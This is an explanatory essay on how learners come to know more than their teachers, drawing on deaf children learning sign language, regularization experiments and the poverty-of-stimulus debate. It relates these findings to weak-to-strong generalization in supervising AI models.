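# How learners come to know more than their teachers, and what that means for overseeing AI models

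## What does it mean for a learner to know more than its teacher?

Simon, a deaf child, learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his deaf parents, who had both started learning it after age 15 and made many mistakes. Yet at seven he signed much more correctly than they did, as Singleton and Newport found in *When learners surpass their models* (2004).

Linguists and psychologists have studied learners like Simon for decades, mostly to find out how children acquire language. How learners come to know more than their teachers now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because people train AI models partly by judging which answers are good, and models increasingly do work that those people cannot fully check. In machine learning, the *supervisor* is the person or system that supplies the examples, labels or judgements, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. A label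 is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" on an email.

### Many rules fit the same evidence

*Underdetermination* means that the evidence a learner has seen fits several rules that disagree about new cases. For example, a pupil asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 may decide that each number doubles the one before, and write 16. But the steps between the numbers are 2 and 4, and if the steps keep growing by two, the next number is 14. The rule "any larger even number" also fits, and allows both answers. More terms would eliminate some of these rules, but however many terms the pupil sees, other rules will still fit them and give different next terms.

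Grammar has the same problem. English speakers turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" by moving "is" to the front. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, sets out three rules that would produce this question: move any auxiliary verb ("is", "will" and the like), move the first one, or move the one that belongs to the main clause. A child who hears only short sentences cannot tell which rule is right. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which English speakers reject, while moving the second, which belongs to the main clause, gives the correct question. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, estimate that sentences that would show children which rule is right make up less than 0.2% of the speech addressed to them, yet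 children settle on the main-clause rule.

So something besides the evidence has to make a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit. This is called its *inductive bias*, though "bias" here doesn't imply unfairness. Every learner needs one. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no about ten cases and has seen the right answers to seven. There are eight ways to fill in the other three, and all eight fit the evidence. For each open case, the answer is yes in four of the eight and no in the other four, so a learner with no preference among them can only guess.

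Machine-learning theorists have generalized this into the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learners are equally accurate on average if every possible learning problem counts equally. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that any procedure working from data alone must have an inductive bias. The paper adds that many standard algorithms also take a model of the problem as an input, so the bias can come from the person who chose that model. It can also come from the terms a learner has for describing things. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a program cannot learn a concept that its language for concepts cannot express.

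A bias can be wrong, but it helps when it matches the world. There is some reason to expect a match. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems tend to have simple structure and that neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI models, are also biased toward simplicity.

### Gaps and errors

A teacher can fall short by giving wrong evidence, or by giving no evidence on some kind of case, which leaves a *gap in the teaching*. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates both with a crude supervisor that labels every document containing "incredible" as positive and every document containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves all others unlabeled. This supervisor wrongly labels "An incredible waste of money" as positive and gives "A dull film" no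 label.

Two students can learn different things from these same labels, depending on how they represent the text. A student that looks only at which words occur may rely entirely on "incredible" and "horrible". It then fits the labels perfectly, repeats their errors and is no use on documents the crude rule doesn't cover. Lang and colleagues compare this with a student that starts from a general representation of sentence meaning, learned earlier from other text. That student improves on the rule where the rule applies and does reasonably well where it does not.

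A learner can know more than its teacher by filling a gap in the teacher's knowledge or by correcting one of the teacher's errors. To fill a gap, the learner only has to generalize correctly from what it has learned, since no training label contradicts the right answer. Correcting an error is different because the learner has to contradict some of the evidence it was trained on.

Learners can still struggle to fill gaps in what they were taught. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained language models (programs that learn to predict text) only on easy chess puzzles, each labeled with the right move. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

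A teacher's errors can be *random* or *systematic*. Imagine two moderators who each mislabel one post in ten. One slips at random, while the other takes every sarcastic post for a sincere one. Nobody could predict the first moderator's errors from the posts themselves. A student that sees enough similar posts will find most of them labelled correctly, so the random errors will have little effect on what it learns. The second moderator's errors follow a pattern that a student could learn. Training on more of this moderator's labels reinforces the mistake, because the rule "treat sarcasm as sincere" fits those labels better than the truth does.

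Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on a set of science questions. They first built supervisors whose every mistake the student could reproduce, and the student ended up little better than its supervisor. They then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as those supervisors. The student trained on these labels scored well above them. Finally, they added random noise to the labels of a supervisor the student could imitate. The student came out about as good as that supervisor had been without the noise, which means it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

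The two kinds of error are harder to separate in practice. A weaker model's labels are not strictly random because, as Lang and colleagues note, the same input always gets the same label. But if a particular student fails to pick up the pattern in the errors, they behave much like noise for that student. We also shouldn't assume that real supervisors are merely noisy. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that weak supervisors often have systematic biases, tied for example to demographic groups or to how the data was collected.

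### Right by what standard?

To say that a learner knows more than its teacher, a researcher needs a standard that does not come from the teacher. If the researcher scores the learner only against the teacher's labels, a perfect copy of the teacher gets the best possible score, and every teacher error that the learner corrects counts as a mistake.

For a child learning a language, native speakers provide the standard. Singleton and Newport compared Simon with his own parents and with eight children whose parents were native signers. For a model, the standard is a set of correct answers that researchers use for scoring but not for training.

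These standards differ in kind. Being correct in a language means doing what fluent speakers do, so fluent speakers cannot all be wrong. The best move in a chess puzzle does not depend on how people play. Some of the "correct" labels that Burns and colleagues used recorded which chatbot answer people had preferred. A student that beat its supervisor on that task had become better at matching human preferences, which is not quite the same as being right.

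Whether a learner counts as knowing more than its teacher also depends on how one adds up the score. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that a model transcends its sources when its average test score is higher than that of the best single source. That definition is sensible, but a higher average can hide new errors. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 questions out of 100 right and the student gets 80. The student may have kept 65 of the supervisor's right answers and corrected 15 of its wrong ones. It has then also introduced five errors that the supervisor could have corrected.

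For tasks that people cannot evaluate, Burns and colleagues note, there will be no correct answers to score against at all.

### How people train a model, and why they may become the weaker side

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text from what came before, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge and skill but does not reliably make it follow instructions. *Fine-tuning* is later training on a narrower task, often with far fewer examples.

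Much of the supervision happens here. People may write example answers for the student to imitate, and they may also compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and train the student to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, works well as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

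That condition is getting harder to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes large gains, especially in mathematics, coding and science, from techniques that let a system compute intermediate steps before it answers. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. They could still label it, but the labels would contain errors, and there would be gaps where nobody understood the code.

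Nobody can yet study that situation in full, so Burns and colleagues had a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the student. The larger model usually did better than the smaller one whose labels it learned from, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization.

### Another source of evidence

A learner may know more than its teacher because it has also learned from somebody else. For example, a child of immigrants may speak the local language better than her parents because she also hears it at school. Simon's case is valuable because it can't be explained this way. *Statistical language learning* (Newport, 2016) reports that only 5–10% of deaf signers are native users of ASL, and that many deaf children learn it from late-learning parents without ever meeting a native signer.

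A pretrained model is closer to the child who goes to school. The text that Burns and colleagues' models had already read very probably included questions much like their science questions, a problem they call "pretraining leakage". A student that corrects its supervisor on such a question may be using what it learned from that text. To get around this, they ran a test with images. The supervisor, an older image classifier, labelled 56.6% of pictures correctly. The student, which drew on a model pretrained on many images without labels, reached 64.2%. It could not have been remembering answers from pretraining, but it still had extra evidence, because the images themselves contained information that the supervisor's labels did not.

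In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a learner's gain over its teacher depends on pretraining. They took 471 saved copies of two language models from successive points in pretraining and trained each copy on a smaller model's judgements of which chatbot answers were more helpful or harmless. The earliest copies failed to beat the smaller model. Later copies beat it, but their performance levelled off before becoming perfect.

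Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is necessary, but this holds at most for large language models, as they partly concede. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed very simple networks with no pretraining, where the student is merely wider than its teacher. Under suitable conditions, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to about a quarter of what it was. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without a second source of evidence, though the models people use always have one.

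Pretraining text also comes from many people, and Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can learn more from a group than from a single teacher. It can average out mistakes that different people make independently, rely on whoever knows the subject, or combine facts when no one person knows them all. In one of their experiments, 100 simulated experts each got only about 20% of a set of invented facts right, and their errors were independent. A model trained on their combined writing correctly answered more than 80% of questions about those facts.

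Comparing a child with a language model needs care because they learn under such different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, while recent large models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). That is around a million times as much language as a child hears by the age of five. Children also hear words in a setting, from people who respond. And a language model's design may unintentionally favour some grammatical patterns. Researchers can at least make the quantities similar. Yang and colleagues trained models on 10 to 50 million words of child-appropriate text and removed the sentences that would have settled the grammatical questions directly. The models still generalized better than chance, but more weakly than children do.

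### Three explanations, two outcomes

When no other source accounts for the extra knowledge, three main explanations remain. The first is *innate bias*, meaning preferences the learner has before any learning. Almost everyone accepts some built-in structure, and as Dupre explains, the dispute is over whether any of it is specific to language. The second is *statistical learning*, in the psychologists' sense of picking up structure from how often items occur and occur together. Infants, for example, find the words in a stream of speech by tracking which syllables tend to follow which. The third is *Bayesian generalization*, in which the learner weighs each candidate rule by how plausible it was beforehand and how probable it makes the evidence. If a sequence starts at 2 and continues with 4 and 8, the rule "double each number" predicts that continuation exactly, whereas "any larger even number"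 allows very many others.

The explanations can be combined, since a Bayesian learner must still get its prior preferences from somewhere. An explanation is useful for oversight if it helps to predict what a student will do where its supervisor is wrong or has given no guidance. The hoped-for outcome is *exceeding the supervisor*, where the student is right in such a case. The dangerous outcome is *confident departure*, where the student goes against or beyond its supervisor and is wrong, but shows no sign of doubt. A student may also copy the supervisor's error.

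Suppose a human reviewer judges a program safe, but the model confidently marks it as dangerous. If the program has a flaw that the reviewer missed, the model has exceeded its supervisor. Otherwise, this is a confident departure. The reviewer can't tell which from the verdict alone, because it is the same in both cases.

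## How do children end up more consistent than the people they learn from?

A single habit seems to explain why Simon corrected many of his parents' errors in ASL but made another of their errors more often than they did.

### What Simon dropped and what he kept

Singleton and Newport tested Simon on ASL verbs of motion, which a signer builds from several meaningful parts, called morphemes, at once. The handshape stands for the kind of thing that moves, such as a vehicle or a plane, and the hand's movement shows where and how the thing travels. A signer can get one morpheme right and another wrong in the same sign, so the researchers could score each type separately.

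By Newport's later account, Simon's parents got these morphemes right about 70–75% of the time, and Simon got them right almost 90% of the time. On most of them he did as well as the children of native signers. His parents might use the right form on one occasion and a different one, or none, on the next. Nothing in the context predicted which, according to *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009). Simon mostly did not reproduce these nearly random errors.

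For vehicles, however, his parents' most common handshape was itself a mistake. According to Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), a mathematical paper also called *When learners surpass their models*, Simon's father used the wrong handshape 67% of the time and his mother 47%, which averages 57% if Simon watched them equally. Simon used it 73% of the time. Hudson Kam and Newport describe him as using it "consistently", which is a bit strong for 73%, but he did use it more than either parent. This is also evidence that Simon wasn't secretly learning from a fluent signer. If he had been, he would have seen the right handshape, and it would be odd for him to use the wrong one even more than his parents did.

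Singleton and Newport argue that Simon took the form his parents used most and used it even more often than they did. This is called *regularizing*, which means turning inconsistent input into a consistent rule. It removed his parents' errors when their most common form was correct, but made the error more consistent when that form was wrong. Similarly, the student models that Burns and colleagues trained on noisy labels lost the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

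A child can favour a form that makes up less than half of what they see. One of Simon's parents signed "plane" correctly 44% of the time and the other 11%, yet Simon got it right 67% of the time. Mandelshtam and Komarova point out that the same habit of favouring the most common form would produce this result if the wrong signs varied so much that each one was rarer than the right one.

Simon did less well on handshapes than on movements. Handshapes belong to a complicated system that even children of native signers learn late, so he may only have been late in learning them. Some handshapes also combine several morphemes, and small error rates on each one compound. A child who gets each of three parts right 90% of the time gets all three right only 73% of the time.

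### One boy and a few others

A single child's case can show that something is possible, but not how common it is or whether the child was just unusually good at languages. Ross and Newport later found a similar outcome in three more deaf children, whose hearing parents had learned ASL late. *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2021) describes a girl called Sarah, who learned ASL entirely from her hearing mother. Her mother produced the required motion morphemes only about 15% of the time, and her substitutes varied a great deal. At ten, Sarah produced the required morphemes 76% of the time.

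That is a much bigger jump than Simon's, which makes it harder to dismiss him as a prodigy. But the evidence still comes from a handful of children studied by overlapping teams, and nobody can test what Sarah would have learned if her mother had made different mistakes.

Hearing children provide some support. Hudson Kam and Newport describe a study by Kotsinas of immigrants' children in Stockholm, who learned Swedish mainly from adults who had learned it late. The children spoke a more consistent version of these adults' Swedish, but they did not end up speaking like ethnic Swedes.

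### Matching the odds

Psychologists had been using lights to study a similar choice since the 1950s. A participant watches two lights that flash one at a time and guesses which will flash next. Suppose light A flashes 70% of the time and light B 30%, with no pattern. Adults soon settle into guessing A about 70% of the time, a habit known as *probability matching*.

This is a poor way to guess. The participant guesses A on 70% of trials and is right on 70% of those, which gives correct guesses on 49% of all trials. The participant guesses B on the other 30% and is right on 30% of those, which adds 9%. The total is 58%, whereas someone who always guessed A would be right 70% of the time.

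A child who always uses the form she hears most often will be correct more often than her parent only if that form is correct. If the parent uses the correct form 70% of the time, a child who matches the parent's usage will also be correct 70% of the time, while a child who always uses the more common form will be correct every time. If the parent's more common form is instead the mistake, a child who matches will be correct 30% of the time, and a child who always uses the more common form will never be correct. In both cases, the child who always uses the more common form predicts the parent's next choice correctly 70% of the time, so she can't tell from the parent's usage alone whether that form is correct.

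A learner can regularize without intending to. Mandelshtam and Komarova imagine a learner whose position on a scale between two forms, A and B, sets how often she uses each. Each time she meets a form, she moves one step towards it. If her teacher uses A 70% of the time and B 30%, then in the long run she is 7/3 times as likely to be at any given point on the scale as at the point one step closer to B. She therefore spends most of her time near the A end, where she almost always uses A.

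On a scale of ten steps, this turns a teacher's 70% into about 93%. It turns 57%, the average for the wrong vehicle handshape, into about 74%, close to Simon's 73%. That match is only weak evidence for the model, since the number of steps is a free choice. Mandelshtam and Komarova proved that with two forms and more than one step, such a learner always ends up using the majority form more than her teacher does. Finer steps make her more consistent but slower to get there. She is also slower when her teacher is less consistent, which might be why Simon lagged on handshapes.

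Mandelshtam and Komarova conclude that a learner can surpass an inconsistent source without any built-in sense of grammar. That seems right, but their learner's stepping rule is itself an inductive bias. Given the same evidence, a learner who counted forms and copied the proportions would stay at 70%.

### Two invented words

In ordinary life, the effect of a parent's errors is hard to separate from everything else about the family. To control what learners heard, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, invented a small language. Its determiners, words like "the", followed nouns in some sentences and were missing at random from others. Adults who learned the language used determiners about as often as they had heard them, but many of the five- to seven-year-olds imposed patterns of their own.

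Austin and colleagues made a simpler version. Over five days, participants watched short films of puppets, such as a lion ramming a bee, and repeated a sentence describing each one. Either "ka" or "po" followed every noun. One followed 67% of nouns and the other 33%, and nothing predicted which would come next. Participants then described new scenes themselves.

Adults used the more common word 67% of the time, almost exactly as often as they had heard it. Children aged five and six used it 86% of the time. (Newport's earlier summary put this at about 90%.) Most of the children were more consistent than that average suggests. By the last day, 11 of the 15 used the more common word every time, or every time but one.

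The researchers then varied the proportions and added an older group of children. In the hardest version, one word followed 40% of nouns, another followed 20%, and ten more followed 4% each.

| How often learners heard the commonest word | Ages 5–6 used it | Ages 7–8 used it | Adults used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 86% | not tested | 67% |
| 60% | 73% | 60% | 63% |
| 40%, with eleven rarer words | 81% | 49% | 45% |

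The groups had only 8 to 16 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But young children differed from adults every time, and most of the difference had disappeared by age seven or eight.

In the 60/40 version, young children heard the rarer of two words 40% of the time and used it only about a quarter of the time. When a word they heard equally often was more common than any alternative, they used it 81% of the time. Children's use of a form seems to depend on whether it is the most common one available, not on how often they hear it, which fits Simon's sign for "plane".

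Not every child settled on the most common word. One of the younger children in the 60/40 version gave each noun its own fixed word, and one of the older children used one word for subjects and the other for objects. The researchers had kept any such pattern out of the language, so the children made up these rules themselves. Newport likewise notes that children sometimes develop their own rules instead of favouring the most frequent form. Such a child is more consistent than her teacher, but she follows a rule that isn't true of the language.

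### When adults regularize

Adults can also become more consistent than what they learn from. With three lights instead of two, they start to guess the most common light more often than it flashes. Hudson Kam and Newport tested the equivalent with words in 2009. In every condition, adults heard a main determiner with 60% of nouns. With the other 40%, they heard either nothing or a random choice among two, four, eight or sixteen other words, depending on the condition. When there were few alternatives, the adults reproduced the mixture. When there were sixteen, each heard 2.5% of the time, they used the main determiner almost always.

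Adults learned all the rare words in a further experiment that gave each one its own predictable place, so the earlier result was not simply a failure to learn them. A large number of alternatives does not always have this effect. The adults in Austin and colleagues' study matched what they heard even in the version with twelve words. The researchers point out that the most common word in their study was less dominant, at 40%, and had a clear runner-up.

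Adults also regularize when they have reason to think the odd forms are mistakes. Chen and Schuler (2022), in *Adults regularize variation when linguistic cues suggest low input reliability*, had 134 adults learn a written language in which one plural ending appeared 60% of the time and four others 10% each. For some participants the four rare endings were unrelated words, and for others they looked like typing errors, such as "kka" or "ja" for "ka". The researchers also told some participants that the sentences came from an earlier participant who had been working under time pressure. Participants regularized more only when they were told this and the rare endings looked like typing errors. In a spoken version, participants regularized more when the rare endings sounded like slips of pronunciation, whatever they had been told about the speaker.

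So an adult may use each form about as often as she hears it because she assumes that the speaker means something by the variation. If she decides that the speaker is making mistakes, she has a reason to ignore the rarer forms. Simon might have had clues that his parents were making mistakes, since they signed less fluently than native signers and made unusual kinds of errors. But Chen and Schuler tested only adults, so we can only guess whether a young child would use such clues for grammar.

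Clues like these wouldn't have helped Simon with the vehicle handshape anyway. A learner can dismiss an odd form as a slip if she knows the normal one, but the mistaken handshape was the one Simon usually saw.

### Variation that children keep

If children regularized everything, they could never learn a real language, because real languages are full of irregular forms. In English, the past tense of "walk" is "walked", but the past tense of "go" is "went". Children go through a stage of saying "goed", but adults say "went" every time, and children eventually learn the exception.

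Austin and colleagues tested this with a second version of the 67/33 language. Four of the six nouns always took one word, and the remaining two always took the other. Overall, children heard each word exactly as often as in the random version. This time they did not regularize. They used the more common word 67% of the time, and by the last day they put the rarer word after the right nouns about 81% of the time, compared with 93% for adults.

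Children can even learn variation that is only partly predictable. Chen and Schuler cite Labov's study of a seven-year-old, David, who sometimes dropped the final "t" in words like "west". Like his parents, he dropped it more often before certain consonants than before vowels, and more often in casual talk. In some experiments, children have smoothed out some of this partly predictable variation, though less than random variation.

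The child must also be able to find the pattern. Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018), in *When regularization gets it wrong*, showed adults and six-year-olds a language with two classifiers, words that go with particular kinds of noun. The meaning of the noun mostly determined which classifier to use. Adults worked this out, but the children missed it and relied too heavily on one classifier, so regularizing removed a real distinction.

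### Why do children do it?

A common explanation is that young children have limited memory, so they store the most common form well and lose track of the others, while adults can remember several. In some experiments that support this, adults who had to do a second task while learning sometimes began to regularize like children. In other experiments, making the task harder had no such effect. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, think memory may play a role but is unlikely to be the main cause. Austin and colleagues' second version also doesn't fit this explanation well. Children learned the rarer word quite well when it had a predictable place, so rarity alone can't explain why they dropped it in the random version.

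Perhaps children know both forms but say only one of them, and Schwab and colleagues found some evidence for this. When the six-year-olds in their study had to choose between the two classifiers instead of producing one, they picked each equally often and were more accurate on nouns they had seen before. The researchers suggest that a child who hasn't fully learned a complex system struggles to retrieve the right word while speaking and falls back on the easy one.

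Austin and colleagues' results are mixed on whether children regularize only in what they say. They asked learners to rate how good various sentences sounded. In the 60/40 version, young children rated the rarer word nearly as highly as the more common one, and well above a word they had never heard, even though they seldom said it. In the version with twelve words, they rated the second most common word much lower than the most common. Only about ten young children took each rating test, and children of that age find such judgements difficult. Simon's scores can't settle the question either, because they record what he signed, not what he recognized. Even if children regularize only in speech, this can still change a language, because younger children hear what older ones say.

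A third possibility is that children start out with a preference for consistency, which a Bayesian would describe as a prior. They would expect one form for one job unless something predicts a difference. This explains two things that limited memory does not. Children would keep variation that is predictable, and some of them would make up a rule where none existed. A child who assigns "ka" to some nouns and "po" to others has more to remember than one who always says "ka", so poor memory is an unlikely reason for her to do it. (Austin and colleagues mention a way around this. Young children may keep separate tallies for each noun, and a small tally can look lopsided by chance.)

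Saying that children prefer consistency can amount to saying that they regularize because they like regularity. A real explanation must also cover where the preference comes from and why it has faded so much by the age of eight. Some linguists hold that children innately expect grammar to follow strict rules. Austin and colleagues don't share that view but accept that their results are compatible with it. The experiments with lights suggest a more general cause, since young children are also more likely than adults to overguess the more common light, and that task involves no grammar.

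These explanations can work together. The psychologist Amy Perfors has suggested that limited memory leads to regularizing only in a learner who already leans towards consistency. That fits the evidence better than memory alone does. It would explain why loading adults' memories makes them regularize only some of the time, and it is consistent with children keeping the variation they can predict. Nobody has shown which of the many abilities that mature between five and eight accounts for the difference.

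### Children with almost no model to copy

Simon and Sarah could regularize the right forms because their parents used them at least some of the time, and a child can't regularize a form that she never sees.

Some deaf children see no sign language because their parents are hearing and don't sign. Many of them develop their own gesture systems, known as *homesign*. Goldin-Meadow and Mylander found that such children put their gestures in regular orders that did not appear in their mothers' gesturing. Hudson Kam and Newport, who are otherwise cautious about how much children invent, accept homesign as clear evidence that children can introduce grammatical structure without language input. So these children were supplying structure that nobody had shown them, whereas Simon was mostly correcting errors. Homesign remains rudimentary compared with a full language, though.

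A fuller language emerged in Nicaragua, where deaf children came together in schools in the 1970s and 1980s and developed a sign language among themselves. Senghas and Coppola found that older signers were inconsistent in how they used space to mark grammatical relations. The young children who learned from them extended the system, which made Nicaraguan Sign Language more complex. Similarly, *Constructing Complexity in a Young Sign Language* reports that older signers of Israeli Sign Language often have several competing ways to mark a relation between parts of a sentence, while younger signers have settled on one or two.

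These cases are weaker evidence than they first seem. Researchers have no detailed record of what each Nicaraguan child saw, so they can't compare a child with her own teachers, as Singleton and Newport did with Simon. The children also signed with one another, so each had many sources. And the change took place across a community over years, so each child may have contributed only a little. Austin and colleagues cite work showing that weak biases in individual learners can add up to strong regularization over several generations.

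These children also had no established language to learn, so although they became more systematic than the people around them, there were no fluent signers who could judge whether they were correct. Simon could have got most of what he signed from his parents' most common forms. But the mothers' gestures lacked the regular order found in homesign, so the homesigning children must have got it from somewhere else.

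## Is the extra knowledge built in?

Homesigning children put their gestures in an order that nobody had shown them. Since the 1960s, Noam Chomsky and other linguists, known as nativists, have argued that all children do something similar when they learn to talk. They say ordinary speech lacks the evidence to settle some rules of grammar, so children must be born with something that fills the gap. Empiricists reply that speech contains enough evidence for a child with good general learning abilities.

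### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The nativists' main argument starts from underdetermination. Yang and colleagues set it out in steps, which come to this for English yes/no questions:

1. A child has to find the right rule among several, including "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb".
2. The speech a child hears is limited and messy, and it does not rule out most of the wrong rules.
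3. Children reliably arrive at the main-clause rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a learner with only general abilities could do this.
5. So children must have an innate bias that is specific to language.

Empiricists mostly accept that children acquire the extra knowledge. They deny that the speech children hear is as poor as nativists claim, or that a general-purpose learner would be limited to what it contains.

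The conclusion also covers the possibility that children could have an innate bias unrelated to grammar, such as a preference for simple rules. Lan, Chemla and Katzir defend the argument in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, but leave open whether the innate knowledge is specific to language or shared with other kinds of thinking.

### What children say and what they hear

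In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested the question rule on children aged three to five. They gave the children prompts such as "Ask him if the man who is tall is in the room", and the children had to ask the question. Children younger than about four and a half got 38% right, and older ones got 80%.

So children do not start out with perfect questions. Nativists put more weight on the kind of mistakes the children made. None of the children made the first-verb mistake, "Is the man who tall is in the room?" Instead, they often added an extra "is", as in "Is the man who is tall is in the room?" This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both verbs in the original sentence are "is", so the extra one at the front could be a copy of either.

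Sentences like "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" and "How could anyone that was awake not hear that?" would decide the matter, but researchers disagree about how often children hear them. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz objected that nativists had asserted that such sentences were almost absent but hadn't counted them, and showed that they were easy to find in print. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that toddlers aren't exposed to the language of newspapers, and estimated that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech addressed to children. Yang and colleagues' estimate of about 0.2% comes from a broader collection that includes film subtitles and simple stories, and they designed their search to overcount rather than undercount.

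Ten million words of this material contain about 1.4 million sentences, so even 0.2% is nearly 3,000 examples and 0.1% is 1,400. Counting could not end the dispute because whether that is enough depends on the learner. Lan and colleagues point out that a count can be too low, because a learner might get the rule from sentences that nobody thought to count, or too high, because the learner might dismiss the rare deciding sentences as noise.

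### What Gold's theorem proves

Nativists have also appealed to a theorem that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold imagined a learner who hears the correct sentences of a language one at a time and guesses the language after each sentence. Nobody tells the learner that a sentence is wrong. The learner succeeds by eventually settling permanently on the right language. Gold proved that if the possible languages include every language with finitely many sentences and at least one with infinitely many, no learner can succeed on all of them.

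Suppose one language is infinite and consists of "It is cold", "It is very cold", "It is very very cold" and so on. Other languages are finite and stop after some number of "very"s. If the true language stops at three, a learner that has guessed the infinite one will never find out it is wrong, because every sentence it hears fits both. A cautious learner can instead always guess the smallest language that fits what it has heard. But if the true language is infinite, that learner will keep hearing longer sentences and never stop changing its guess.

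This proves that a learner who hears only correct sentences must rule out some languages in advance. It doesn't prove that children have innate grammar, because any restriction of the right kind would do, whatever its source. Gold's standard of success is also far stricter than anything we ask of children. His learner must learn from sentences in any order, even one designed to mislead, and must get the language exactly right, whereas a child who ends up speaking slightly differently from her parents has still learned English. And if sentences arrive at their usual frequencies, a learner can treat the long absence of "very very very very cold" as a clue, which Gold's learner could not do.

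### Networks that read as much as a child hears

Researchers can train a neural network without the deciding sentences, which they can't do with a child. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* compares this to a proof of possibility. If a network with no built-in grammar still learns the rule, those sentences aren't necessary for learning it, though children may learn it some other way.

PoSH-Bench, a test by Yang and colleagues, does this for question formation and three other parts of English grammar that nativists often cite, using training sets about the size of a child's language input. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. The researchers removed the sentences that would directly settle the rules for questions and for words like "herself". They then checked 1,000 of the remaining sentences that were most likely to settle the question rule, and found none that did.

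They tested each model on thousands of pairs of sentences, each pair with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one, and counted how often the model assigned the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

| Rule | Right and wrong examples | 10M words | 30M words | 50M words |
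|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming yes/no questions | "Will the man who did read the book leave?" / "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| Islands: phrases that a question word cannot come out of | "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" / "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68% | 72% | 72% |
| Binding: whom "herself" can refer to | "The boy said the girl likes herself" / "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 53% | 58% | 65% |
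| When "want to" can become "wanna" | "When do you wanna laugh?" / "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 78% | 70% | 85% |

Every score in the table is better than chance by a margin too large to be luck. Neither the LSTM, an older type of network, nor a simple model that looks only at short runs of words beat chance by such a margin on all four rules.

Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to these rules. That seems fair for islands and "wanna". But a model that scores 54% on questions has hardly learned to form them. More text did not help, since the score after 100 million words, with the deciding sentences left in, was 52%, no better than chance. The averages also hide failures, such as one type of island on which the models chose the ungrammatical sentence more often than not.

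Children learn binding faster than the transformers did. In earlier studies, children's scores rose from about 58% at age four to 89% at six, while the transformers reached only 73% after 100 million words. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differed, but the difference in tasks probably doesn't explain the models' slow progress.

The missing sentences don't explain it either. When Yang and colleagues put the deciding sentences back at their natural rate, scores did not consistently improve. So the old argument about how many of these sentences children hear may matter less than both sides assumed, at least for learners like these. Training on far more text of every kind does help. GPT-2, which has the same basic design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79% on questions, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored above 96%.

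If children do better with less, perhaps the networks lack a bias that children have. Yang and colleagues tried adding three, using the 10-million-word set:

- They trained a network on strings of nested brackets before it saw any English, to get it used to structures inside structures.
- They steered a network's attention, the mechanism by which it connects words to one another, along the grammatical tree of each sentence.
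- They made a network concentrate on recent words at first and gradually relaxed this limit, to imitate a young child's growing memory.

The grammatical trees gave the largest improvement on broad tests of grammar, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench the gains were small and uneven. The trees helped somewhat with questions and binding, and the brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. No bias closed the gap with children, which counts against the idea that adding any preference for nested structure would be enough. The results don't rule out that children have such a bias, since the researchers tried only one version of each.

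### Sentences with two words missing

Lan and colleagues reach a more nativist conclusion from a rarer kind of sentence. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" stands for a person who would otherwise be named after "with". Linguists call the empty place after "with" a gap. English speakers normally reject a gap inside the subject of a clause, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon". But the sentence becomes acceptable if "you" is also removed, which leaves a second gap. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" means that I know which person will soon be annoyed by John's talking to them. The gap after "talking to" is called a *parasitic gap* because it is allowed only when the other gap is present.

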